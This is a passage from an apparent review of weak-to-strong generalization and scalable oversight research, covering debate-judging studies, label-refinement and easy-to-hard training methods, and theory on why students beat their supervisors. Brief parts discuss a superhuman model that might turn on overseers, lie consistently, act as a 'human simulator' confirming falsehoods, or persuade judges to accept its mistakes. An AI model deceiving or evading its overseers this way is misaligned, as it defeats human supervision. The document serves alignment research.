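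Using one approach to check the other suited Leike, who disliked having to take a "leap of faith on generalization" on tasks that nobody can evaluate. A superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking that leap, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. Weak-to-strong generalization would still be useful as a check on a model trained by other means, and nobody would have to rely on it alone.

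He extended this into a general strategy for catching lies: check a model's claims against those of copies trained by weak-to-strong techniques, against its answers to the same question asked differently, and against what researchers find in its internals. Each added check makes it harder to lie consistently, until no existing model is capable of it. This works only if the checks fail in different cases. A copy that had become a human simulator, for example, would confirm any falsehood that people already believe.

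Leike also roughly estimated how the approaches might together bridge the gap of four orders of magnitude in compute that OpenAI's plan assumed. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude, and the relative ease of judging work rather than producing it might cover one or two more. Scalable oversight or other techniques would need to cover the remaining one or two. He reported that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, two to three orders of magnitude separated the responses contractors could write from those they could judge.

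Leike's sum is doubtful because it treats the gains as independent. Scalable oversight often relies on the ease of checking too, so the sum may count part of the same advantage twice.

### A method or a test bed

Both essays treat weak-to-strong generalization as one kind of technique and scalable oversight as another. In January 2025 a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, objected that this confuses a method with a problem. Burns and colleagues had introduced their experiment as an analogy for people supervising superhuman models, which is close to what scalable oversight originally meant. Bowman and colleagues, for example, had defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. On the contributor's view, a small model supervising a large one is an analogy for the oversight problem, and researchers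 should use it to develop solutions.

The contributor also asked what a weak-to-strong technique would consist of. Some proposals to combine the approaches seem to offer nothing beyond the hope that a capable model will generalize well from flawed labels. If the strong model is not deceptive, as OpenAI's plan assumes, it is unclear why anyone would want a weak model's labels instead of the strong model's own. One answer is that people, rather than a weak model, will eventually provide the labels.

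The 2023 paper supports much of this reading. Burns and colleagues wrote that researchers could use their setup to compare scalable oversight methods with "generalization-based methods", which makes sense only if the setup is separate from the methods. But the phrase also implies that generalization-based methods exist, and the paper's alignment plan lists weak-to-strong techniques beside scalable oversight. The auxiliary confidence loss is clearly a generalization-based method, since it changes how the student learns without changing the labels, while plain fine-tuning on weak labels is ordinary supervised learning.

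"Weak-to-strong generalization" can refer to the experimental setup, the effect, or a loose family of training methods, and much of the dispute arises because people don't specify which they mean. Later authors have tended to use "scalable oversight" as the broader term. Both *Confirmation bias* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) discuss the OpenAI paper under that heading.

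### What debate does for a weak judge

Combining the approaches can help only if AI assistance improves a weak supervisor's judgments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weak models in place of people, as OpenAI had. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge model then chose an answer. The researchers sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

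For comparison, the judge also answered alone, or after questioning a single "consultant" that argued for an answer chosen at random. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy across the tasks. As the researchers acknowledged, this is a low bar, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with the judge answering alone is more informative:

| Judge | Only the debaters can read the source article | Judge and debaters have the same text |
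|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = .1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

Debate mostly helped when the debaters could quote an article that the judge had not seen, and even then judges did better by reading the article themselves. When the debaters' only advantage over the judge was greater ability, debate helped little or not at all. This second result is more worrying for the oversight of superhuman AI, whose advantage over people will go beyond access to documents they haven't read.

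Kenton and colleagues also studied what happens when the strong model argues for its own answer. A judge facing a lone consultant tended to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent arguing back, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers but was also less accurate when the strong model was right. This matters for weak-to-strong training because, if the strong model has persuaded the supervisor to accept its mistakes, the labels will repeat them and training will do little to correct them.

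Kenton and colleagues did not train a student on the judgments, so their study measured only the quality of the labels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) later used debate as a training signal. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, further turns of debate kept its judgments more reliable, and the model trained on those judgments became more accurate.

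*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why the results vary. In the study, a critic assessed a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique helped about as much as a full exchange.

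Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the results for AI judges were mixed. Experiments with weak models may therefore underestimate how much debate can help people. However, the comparison is somewhat uneven, because some of the AI judges were right about 85% of the time before the debate and had less room to improve.

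### Training a student on assisted labels

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches within two months of the OpenAI paper. A 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model labelled answers to science exam questions with help from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A second copy of the larger model was the student.

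| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background information on the question | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background information, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| Three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background information raised the supervisor's accuracy by 7.3 points but the student's by only 2.2, so the student's lead shrank from 15 points to about 10. The gains therefore add up only partly in this case. One likely reason is that the background information came from the same model that became the student, which already contained much of it.

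Debate made the results slightly worse. When asked directly, the small model correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the answer to what organic chemistry studies, but it accepted that answer after reading both sides of the debate. Sang and colleagues suspected that the long, conflicting arguments confused it.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), of Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, got better results with a larger supervisor in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Two copies of the larger model argued for and against each answer in three turns. The researchers added the transcript to the question and trained the smaller model on these longer examples with correct labels, so that it could learn to use the arguments. They trained four such supervisors, each on a different set of debates, and averaged their predictions to label new questions for the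 student.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Anthropic preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model without help | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Student, plain fine-tuning | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Student, labels from debate | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |
| PGR, plain fine-tuning | 44.1% | 51.3% | 30.4% | 35.0% |
| PGR, labels from debate | 76.5% | 69.2% | 56.5% | 70.0% |

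The student's accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. The increases in performance gap recovered (PGR) look large because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was never wider than four points. On the preference data, even the ceiling model did about as well as guessing, so a PGR of 70% there means very little.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from debate. The student scored at most 0.2 points higher with a single supervisor that had read one set of debates than with plain fine-tuning. Most of the improvement appeared only when Lang and colleagues combined four supervisors that had each read different debates. They did not report results for four supervisors without debates, which would have shown what averaging alone contributes. Two alternatives in which only one model argued did no better overall than plain fine-tuning, which counts in favour of debate.

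PGR in this study measures the student's gain over the unassisted small model, so it combines the effect of better labels with the effect of generalization. Separating the two requires the accuracy of the four assisted supervisors, which Lang and colleagues did not report. If the supervisors' averaged predictions were already right 92.6% of the time on SciQ, debate produced the whole gain by improving the labels, and the student only matched its supervisors.

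## How researchers changed the task and the supervisor

Debate was an attempt to give the weak supervisor better information. Other researchers who extended OpenAI's experiment in 2024 tried new kinds of task or used several supervisors at once. Some dropped the weak supervisor and trained the student only on easy problems with correct labels.

### Image recognition

OpenAI had run one small experiment with images. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, tested many more pairs of image classifiers and proposed a new version of the auxiliary confidence loss. In OpenAI's version, researchers choose how much the student's own answer counts, and that weight is the same for every question. Guo and colleagues calculated a separate weight *β* for each image *x*:

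$$L=(1-\beta(x))\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\beta(x)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)$$

$$\beta(x)=\frac{\exp\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)}{\exp\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)+\exp\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_w(x)\big)}$$

Here *f̂*(*x*) is the student's first choice of category and *f̂*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) is the supervisor's. The student was meant to rely on its own answer when it was confident and on the supervisor's otherwise.

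The published formula seems to do the opposite. Cross-entropy with a single category is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives that category, so the weight simplifies to

$$\beta=\frac{p_w}{p_s+p_w}$$

where *p*<sub>s</sub> is the student's probability for its own first choice and *p*<sub>w</sub> is its probability for the supervisor's. When the two choices are the same, *β* is 0.5. If the student gives its own choice 0.9 and the supervisor's 0.05, *β* falls to about 0.05, and the training target is almost entirely the supervisor's label. The student's answer counts least when it is surest that the supervisor is wrong. Either the code differs from the formula or the method's gains have some other cause.

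The gains over OpenAI's loss are small in any case. The table shows the accuracy of students trained only on the supervisor's labels. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 categories.

| Dataset | Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Plain training | OpenAI's confidence loss | Adaptive loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32×4 | 72.40% | 77.92% | 78.25% | 78.48% | 79.90% |
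| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-V2, ResNet-50 | 66.85% | 73.32% | 74.48% | 74.67% | 80.43% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, ViT-B | 80.36% | 82.32% | 82.38% | 82.51% | 83.53% |

For these three pairs, performance gap recovered (PGR) works out to about 81%, 58% and 68% with the adaptive loss, and 78%, 56% and 64% with OpenAI's. The comparison is fair because Guo and colleagues ran both losses on the same models, but the difference in accuracy was at most about 0.4 points.

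In most of their other experiments, the student learned from the weak supervisor and from correct labels at the same time. This allowed some students to outperform the same networks trained on the whole dataset. For ViT-B on ImageNet, the combination raised accuracy from 83.53% to 83.86%. The method may be useful for building image classifiers, but these experiments do not test supervision by a weak model alone.

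The CIFAR-100 students also appear to have had no pretraining. If so, they beat their supervisors by 4 to 8 points without any prior knowledge for the labels to elicit. A student can apparently outperform its supervisor for reasons other than elicitation, such as a network design better suited to the task.

### Specialists instead of one generalist

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, stayed closer to OpenAI's image experiment. They first retrained the last layer of the supervisor, AlexNet, for different lengths of time and found that PGR fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker. They wanted to know whether several weak supervisors, each knowing one area well as human specialists do, could make up for this loss.

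A vote among supervisors works when most of them are right, but it fails when only one has the relevant knowledge. Somebody then has to decide which supervisor to believe, and the usual methods for learning this require correct labels. Liu and Alahi used the student instead:

1. The student learns from a generalist that covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories.
2. Two specialists, each covering 500 categories, label every image. The researchers keep the label from the specialist whose prediction is closest to the student's.
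3. They discard labels that look doubtful and train the student on the rest.
4. They repeat this with four specialists covering 250 categories each, then with eight covering 125 each.

The student chooses the specialist itself but can still benefit from it, because the student may recognise that a picture shows a bird, for example, without being able to name the species. To find doubtful labels, the researchers trained an extra student for each specialist. They kept a label only if the specialist roughly agreed with its own student and that student roughly agreed with the main student.

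With eight specialists and the filtering, PGR on ImageNet was more than 15 percentage points higher than with the single generalist. DomainNet contains pictures in six styles, from quick sketches to photographs. On that dataset, six specialists raised PGR by 17 points when the labels were single categories and by 14 points when they were probabilities.

Some of the specialists' advantage comes from how the researchers divided the task. Each time they doubled the number of specialists, the accuracy of the right specialist for an image rose by more than 5 points. But choosing among 125 categories, as a specialist does, is easier than choosing among 1,000, as a generalist does, and picking the right specialist already rules out seven eighths of the categories. The student picks the specialist, and it achieved about two thirds of the possible gain. The method therefore depends on a student that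 already knows roughly what each picture shows.

A simpler approach is to combine several models that each handle the whole task, as *EnsemW2S* and *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* did. When Sang and colleagues combined several runs of their supervisor, the student gained very little. Combining models removes only the mistakes that the models don't all share, and a good student may already be ignoring many of those.

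### Worked solutions in place of labels

OpenAI's students had to answer yes or no, name a chess move or score a reply. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) had the weak supervisor write out solutions to mathematics problems, which the student learned to imitate. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The student was Llama 2 70B, and the supervisors were Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each supervisor first learned from correct solutions to half the training problems.

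Plain fine-tuning did badly. With Gemma as supervisor, the student solved 29.0% of the GSM8K test problems, only slightly more than Gemma's 25.2%. On MATH it solved 10.0%, less than Gemma's 11.6%. OpenAI's confidence loss could not help here because it requires a fixed set of possible answers.

Yang and colleagues therefore had the student help select its own training data. In the first stage, the student solves the training problems with four of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt as examples. The researchers keep only the problems on which student and supervisor reach the same final answer, and fine-tune the student on the supervisor's solutions, the student's own, or both. EleutherAI had found no consistent benefit from dropping suspicious labels, but it was working with yes/no questions, on which two models can easily agree by chance. When the answer is a number, they are much less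 likely to agree on a wrong one. On GSM8K, 88% to 92% of the selected answers were correct.

The second stage uses the supervisor's mistakes. The student solves each problem ten times, and if at least six attempts give the same answer, the researchers treat that answer as correct. They then pair a solution that reaches it with one that does not, and one of the two is always the supervisor's. In one problem, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor overlooked the word "twice" and answered 15, while the student's usual answer was 25. The researchers then train the student to make solutions like its own more likely and solutions like the supervisor's less likely.

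The table gives the GSM8K results, using the best version of the student at each stage.

| | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 25.2% | 33.8% | 59.5% |
| Student's accuracy after the first stage | 60.1% | 63.8% | 68.4% |
| Student's accuracy after the second stage | 64.5% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| PGR, plain fine-tuning | 8.3% | 22.5% | 14.6% |
| PGR, first stage | 75.7% | 78.5% | 71.4% |

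These figures imply a ceiling of about 72%, which the student reached with Mistral as its supervisor.

Prompting alone achieved most of the very large improvement over plain fine-tuning. With four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt, the student solved 56.5% of the problems, and the first stage raised this to 60.1%. When the researchers chose the four examples more carefully, prompting alone reached 64.1% and fine-tuning added less than a point. Plain fine-tuning had evidently left the student much worse than prompting did, so it was an easy baseline to beat. In the second stage, the supervisor's errors were useful. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, this stage raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2%, whereas accuracy fell slightly when the researchers used the same training algorithm but built the pairs entirely from the student's own solutions.

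The method works less well when the student is usually wrong. On MATH, student and supervisor agreed so rarely that with Gemma only 448 of 6,000 problems were selected, and the researchers had to add others at random. With Llama 2 7B, only 46% of the selected answers were correct. In the second stage, one training algorithm lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points and another raised it by 1.0 to 2.2 points, to between 15% and 17%. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so none of these changes is conclusive on its own. Yang and colleagues also reported that the student scored above its ceiling on the two hardest levels of MATH, but the test includes only 262 such problems.

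They ran a last experiment on OlympicArena, a very difficult set of problems published after the student model, Llama 3 70B. The researchers gave the supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, no correct solutions, and nobody supplied answers to the 6,020 training problems. That makes the experiment closer to people supervising a superhuman model. The supervisor solved 11.8% of the test problems. The student solved 12.5% after plain fine-tuning and 15.7% after the two stages together. But the difference between the student's two scores is ten problems out of 313, and the experiment had no ceiling model, so it has no PGR to compare with other results.

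### Correct labels for easy problems

A weak supervisor tends to make mistakes on hard problems. People might avoid most of these mistakes by labelling only the problems they can solve reliably and hoping that the student generalizes to the rest. Burns and colleagues called this easy-to-hard generalization and tested it in an appendix to the OpenAI paper. They trained the student on correct labels for easy problems only, without a weak supervisor.

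Chess puzzles suit this test because the website they come from gives each one an Elo rating, based on how often people of known strength solve it. The researchers counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300, and compared them with the same models without fine-tuning.

Training on easy puzzles improved accuracy over the whole test set, even with the lowest cutoff. The models also improved on harder puzzles than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. An average over all puzzles doesn't show this failure on the problems for which people would need the method. The ratings are an imperfect guide to difficulty for the models, because they measure how hard a whole sequence of moves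 is for people, while the models had to find only the first move.

The language tasks have no such ratings, so Burns and colleagues used models to define difficulty. A question's difficulty was the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly, provided that all larger models did too. For example, if only the second-smallest of four models gets a question wrong, the question's difficulty is the size of the third. The researchers then trained models on questions up to a given difficulty, always with the same number of examples. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder questions, which shows that a lack of hard examples lowers accuracy even when every label is correct. Large models still often did well after training only on easy questions.

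In a third test, GPT-4 compared pairs of questions and judged which was easier, and the researchers trained models on the easiest 30% or 50%. In preliminary results, these models generalized very well to the harder questions, and accuracy rose more steeply with model size than in the main experiments. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context can make them easier. If the ratings were partly noise, the "easy" training set also contained hard questions, and the results exaggerate how well the models generalized from easy questions to hard ones.

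### Ten easy examples

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They used four public question sets: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and GSM8K word problems. They defined difficulty in seven ways, including six human-based measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. Their main model was Llama 2 70B.

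They measured success with the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard}-\text{unsupervised}}$$

All three scores are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the strong model after training on easy or hard questions with correct labels, and "unsupervised" refers to the same model with no training examples. PGR, by contrast, uses the weak supervisor's score as its baseline. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, the unsupervised strong model 75%, the strong model trained on easy questions 79% and the one trained on hard questions 80%. PGR is then 95%, while SGR is 80% because it counts only improvement over the unsupervised model. SGR is therefore stricter whenever the unsupervised strong model already beats the weak supervisor, and Hase and colleagues found that it often did, by a wide margin.

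SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. With ten examples in the prompt, easy and hard examples worked equally well on the two sets of science questions. When the researchers replaced the examples with trivial ones in the same format, the results changed, so the model was not merely learning what an answer should look like. They concluded that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, more or less regardless of its difficulty. Ten high-school questions can hardly teach a model college physics, which supports this conclusion.

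Training on easy questions usually gave higher accuracy on hard tests for the same money if hard questions cost twice as much to label. The same was true on the high-school and college questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

The result weakened as the gap between training and testing grew. On college science questions, SGR was 74% when the examples came from eighth-grade science and 57% when they came from third-grade science. Figures for GSM8K were also lower when the researchers fine-tuned the model instead of prompting it. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining and remembered the answers to the hard ones. People had also answered all of these questions before, which will not be true of the problems for which superhuman models are most needed.

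### Learning to judge harder mathematics

A model trained on easy problems may generalize better at judging solutions than at writing them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* on MATH, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty. They used correct solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The models were two sizes of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

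They first fine-tuned the models to write solutions. The larger model solved 35.4% of the test problems after training on all five levels and 32.2% after training on only the easy ones. The smaller model solved 31.4% and 30.0%, respectively. The loss looks small, partly because almost half of the test problems are from the easy levels.

They then trained reward models on the easy levels. Some were trained to predict whether the final answer was right, some whether each step was right, and some both. Judging each step is a promising way to reach harder problems, because a long proof may contain the same kinds of algebraic step as a short one. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the final answer by a vote, weighting each solution by its reward model score.

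The reward models improved the results most clearly on levels 4 and 5, for which their training data included no correct solutions. The larger Llemma solved 52.5% of the test problems when a reward model chose among 1,024 solutions per problem, compared with 46.0% when an unweighted vote chose among 256. Some of the difference may come from the larger number of solutions.

Sun and colleagues also used a reward model to train the smaller Llemma by reinforcement learning. It then solved 34.0% of the 500 problems, 13 more than the same model solved after fine-tuning on correct solutions to problems from all five levels. They chose not to report anything like PGR because the fraction of a gap recovered means little if the supposed ceiling is lower than the result.

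These results depended on supervision from models more capable than Llemma. The solutions that stood in for human demonstrations came from GPT-4 in one dataset and ChatGPT in the other, and only the first dataset had step-by-step labels from people. The supervisor was therefore not weak even on easy problems, so the experiments show that good supervision on those problems helps with hard ones.

### Which setup is closer to human supervision

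People make more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones. A mathematics teacher, for example, will make very few errors when marking arithmetic and many when marking research-level proofs. Much research on noisy labels instead assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Such random errors are also unusually easy to overcome. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random in a small experiment, the student became far more accurate than its labels.

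Training on easy problems is a better model of human supervision when people know which problems are too hard for them. They can then leave those unlabelled, and the labels they do give will be mostly right. This is often true in mathematics, where a person who can't follow a proof usually notices.

Training on easy cases represents human supervision less well when people are wrong without knowing it. A reviewer who overlooks a hidden flaw in a program may count the program as an easy case and label it safe. The labels then contain systematic errors, as they do when a small model supervises a large one.

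Correct labels for easy problems also solve only part of the problem that Christiano and colleagues described. They remove the mistakes that favour a human simulator over a truthful model, but the two then fit the labels equally well. The student's behaviour on hard problems depends on which of them it learns more readily.

Burns and colleagues left open which setup is more relevant. In the easy-to-hard setup, the model is trained on easy questions with correct labels and then used on hard ones, while in their main setup the labels are misleading. People supervising a superhuman model will probably face both difficulties at once.

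### Later tests

These methods are hard to rank because the researchers used different models and measured their gains against different baselines. Only Guo and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's confidence loss. Liu and Alahi compared theirs with a single supervisor. Their student was a newer image model than OpenAI's, with a different ceiling, and their AlexNet had received less training, so their 15-point gain cannot be added to the PGR of 41.5% that OpenAI reported for its own larger image model. Yang and colleagues compared their method with plain fine-tuning on a task that OpenAI had not tried.

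*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared the main methods on the same models. It used OpenAI's pair of AlexNet and ViT-B/8 for images, and pairs from the Llama and Qwen families for text. Its baselines were the confidence loss, the adaptive confidence loss, bootstrapping, the Bayesian combination of supervisors and co-supervised learning. Co-supervised learning had to be adapted to the new setup.

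Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) studied label refinement in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. In this family of methods, which includes the first stage of Yang and colleagues' procedure, the strong model sees some of the supervisor's answers and writes better ones, which then become the training data. In a test on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the strong model, refinement did better than training directly on the weak answers, which taught the model no mathematical reasoning, but worse than training on answers from a more capable model.

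They argued that more data would not close this gap. They assumed that a strong model has several ways of answering, and that alignment changes only how often it uses each. Under this assumption, they proved that neither plain weak training nor refinement settles on the desired behaviour, however many examples there are. Plain training passes on the supervisor's bias, while refinement makes the desired way of answering more likely but does not eliminate all the others.

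Somerstep and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-4o mini a persona, using answers from four weaker models. Training it directly on those answers made its own answers less accurate, while refinement kept them accurate but conveyed only part of the persona. A third method avoided both problems. The researchers sampled answers from the strong model, sorted them into clusters, and fine-tuned the model on the cluster most similar to the weak models' answers. The weak models only had to indicate which behaviour people wanted, and the strong model supplied the examples. This is close to what OpenAI meant by elicitation, but it works only if the strong model already shows that behaviour some of the time and the behaviour forms a recognisable cluster. The researchers doubted that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

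All of these methods also need a student that has learned enough before it is trained on weak labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with hundreds of copies of Pythia and OLMo models saved at different points in pretraining. Students from early in pretraining failed to outperform their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later, and it tended to be stronger in models that represented high-level concepts linearly. Guo and colleagues' students on CIFAR-100 seem to have managed without pretraining, and Yao and colleagues acknowledged that the effect can occur without it under particular conditions. For language models, though, their results suggest that no method of cleaning or combining weak labels will make up for a student's having little relevant knowledge.

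## Why a student can outperform its teacher

Plain fine-tuning rewards a student most for copying its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, so if the student ends up more accurate, something must have kept it from copying exactly. Researchers had known since at least 2006 that a model trained on another model's outputs can outperform that model, but the usual theory of learning from weak labels did not explain this. In May 2024, three groups published explanations. Two proved that students can improve on weak labels, while the third argued that plain fine-tuning gains little and that researchers should use the labels differently.

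### Mistakes that are hard to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) begins with a supervisor much simpler than a language model, a rule that labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible", negative if they contain "horrible", and gives no label if they contain neither. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by giving weight only to those two words, and it then learns nothing beyond the rule. A student that uses a pretrained language model's representations does better in two ways. It correctly labels some reviews that the rule gets wrong, which the researchers call pseudolabel correction, and it classifies reviews that contain neither word, which they call coverage expansion.

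Their explanation is that similar reviews usually have the same correct answer but may have different labels. Suppose a critic loves a film and praises its "horrible" villain, so the rule labels the review negative. Another critic expresses the same opinion but calls the villain "incredible", and the rule labels that review correctly. If the student gives paraphrases the same answer, it can copy the wrong label only by also getting correctly labelled paraphrases wrong, which raises its training error.

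This works only if the wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, meaning examples so similar that the student should treat them alike. Lang and colleagues call the condition expansion. Among examples with the same correct answer, let *G* be those with correct labels and *B* those with wrong ones. Take any sufficiently large part *U* of *G* that a student could classify correctly and consistently, and let *N*(*U*) be its neighbours. For some constant *c*, the condition is

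$$\frac{P(N(U)\cap B)}{P(B)}>c\,\frac{P(U)}{P(G)}$$

where *P* is the share of all examples. If *c* is 0.8, half of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours that make up more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones.

For a student that always treats neighbours alike, they proved that

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{disagreement with the labels}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where *α*, the share of wrong labels, is below one half and the disagreement is not too large. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, *c* is 0.8 and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels. Its error is then at most 16%. Without the condition it could be as high as 40%, since the student might have rejected only correct labels. A more general version of the theorem allows a student that treats most examples like most of their neighbours, which is more realistic for a language model.

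The researchers tested this on film reviews from IMDb, using GPT-4 and another model to write paraphrases. The table covers reviews the rule had labelled and gives the student's worst result in five runs.

| Correct answer | Measured *c* | Rule's error | Student's error | Upper bound from the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 37% |

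The student corrected labels only where expansion was high, as the bounds suggested. On reviews the rule had left unlabelled, its error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This is a small test on one task, but few theoretical papers on the subject check their main assumption.

Expansion fails when a supervisor makes the same mistake on every version of a question. A two-word rule changes its label when the wording changes, but a person with a false belief will probably give the same wrong answer to any paraphrase. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect a student to correct its supervisor's careless mistakes than its misconceptions.

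In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) built on this account by asking which examples help most. They pointed to "overlap" examples, which contain both a simple pattern that the supervisor recognises and a harder one that only the student can learn. The supervisor uses the simple pattern to label these examples correctly, and the student learns the harder pattern from those labels.

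### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked at the functions a student can learn instead of the similarity between examples. They defined misfit as the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels after training, and proved that

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}$$

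If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. The theorem makes no assumption about the supervisor, but it has four conditions:

- The task is to predict a number, and "error" means the average squared difference.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so that averaging any two of them gives another function in the set.
- One of these functions gives the correct answer everywhere.
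- Training finds the function closest to the supervisor's over all possible data, not just over a sample.

In the proof, each function is a point, and the squared error between two functions is the squared distance between their points. Training moves the student to the point in its set that is nearest to the supervisor. The correct function is also in the set, and the student could take a small step towards it without leaving the set. That step cannot bring the student closer to the supervisor, because the student is already at the nearest point. The angle at the student between the supervisor and the correct function is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the supervisor's squared error is then at least the student's squared error plus the squared distance between student and supervisor.

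For example, suppose the student can represent only the functions on a straight line, and the correct function is one of them. The supervisor's error of 0.30 consists of 0.18 along the line and 0.12 at right angles to it. The student ends up at the point on the line closest to the supervisor, so it keeps the 0.18 and loses the 0.12. A student therefore avoids only the supervisor's mistakes that it cannot represent, and one flexible enough to represent them all would do no better than the supervisor.

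In simulations with small neural networks, the gain almost exactly matched the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also had eight small supervisors each teach a larger model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The student with the lowest value for supervisor's error minus misfit was also the most accurate, but all eight students' gains were smaller than their misfits, by 0.04 to 0.17.

A second theorem allows for this by adding terms for a student that cannot match the correct function and for a limited number of labels. These terms can easily be as large as the misfit. The terms for limited labels shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

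Training only a linear layer on top of a fixed network satisfies the convexity condition, but fine-tuning the whole network, as OpenAI usually did, does not, because one network generally cannot produce the average of the outputs of two networks of the same size. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with cross-entropy, the loss in OpenAI's experiments. They also relaxed the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted mixture of several strong models, although in practice the student is a single model. This version of the result has an extra error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

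### Do different models teach each other more?

If students gain by rejecting mistakes they do not share, they should gain more from supervisors whose mistakes are unlike their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested this with language models. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what chance would produce:

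$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly and a student 80%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the questions. If they actually agree on 81%, their similarity is (0.81 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.5. The researchers' version of this measure uses the models' probabilities, so two models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as similar even though their answers differ.

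Over 180 training runs, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor (*p* < .01). This is the best empirical support for the idea behind misfit, although the tasks may differ in other ways that affect the gain. The researchers suggested that weak supervisors have some knowledge that strong students lack. If so, the usual ceiling may be too low.

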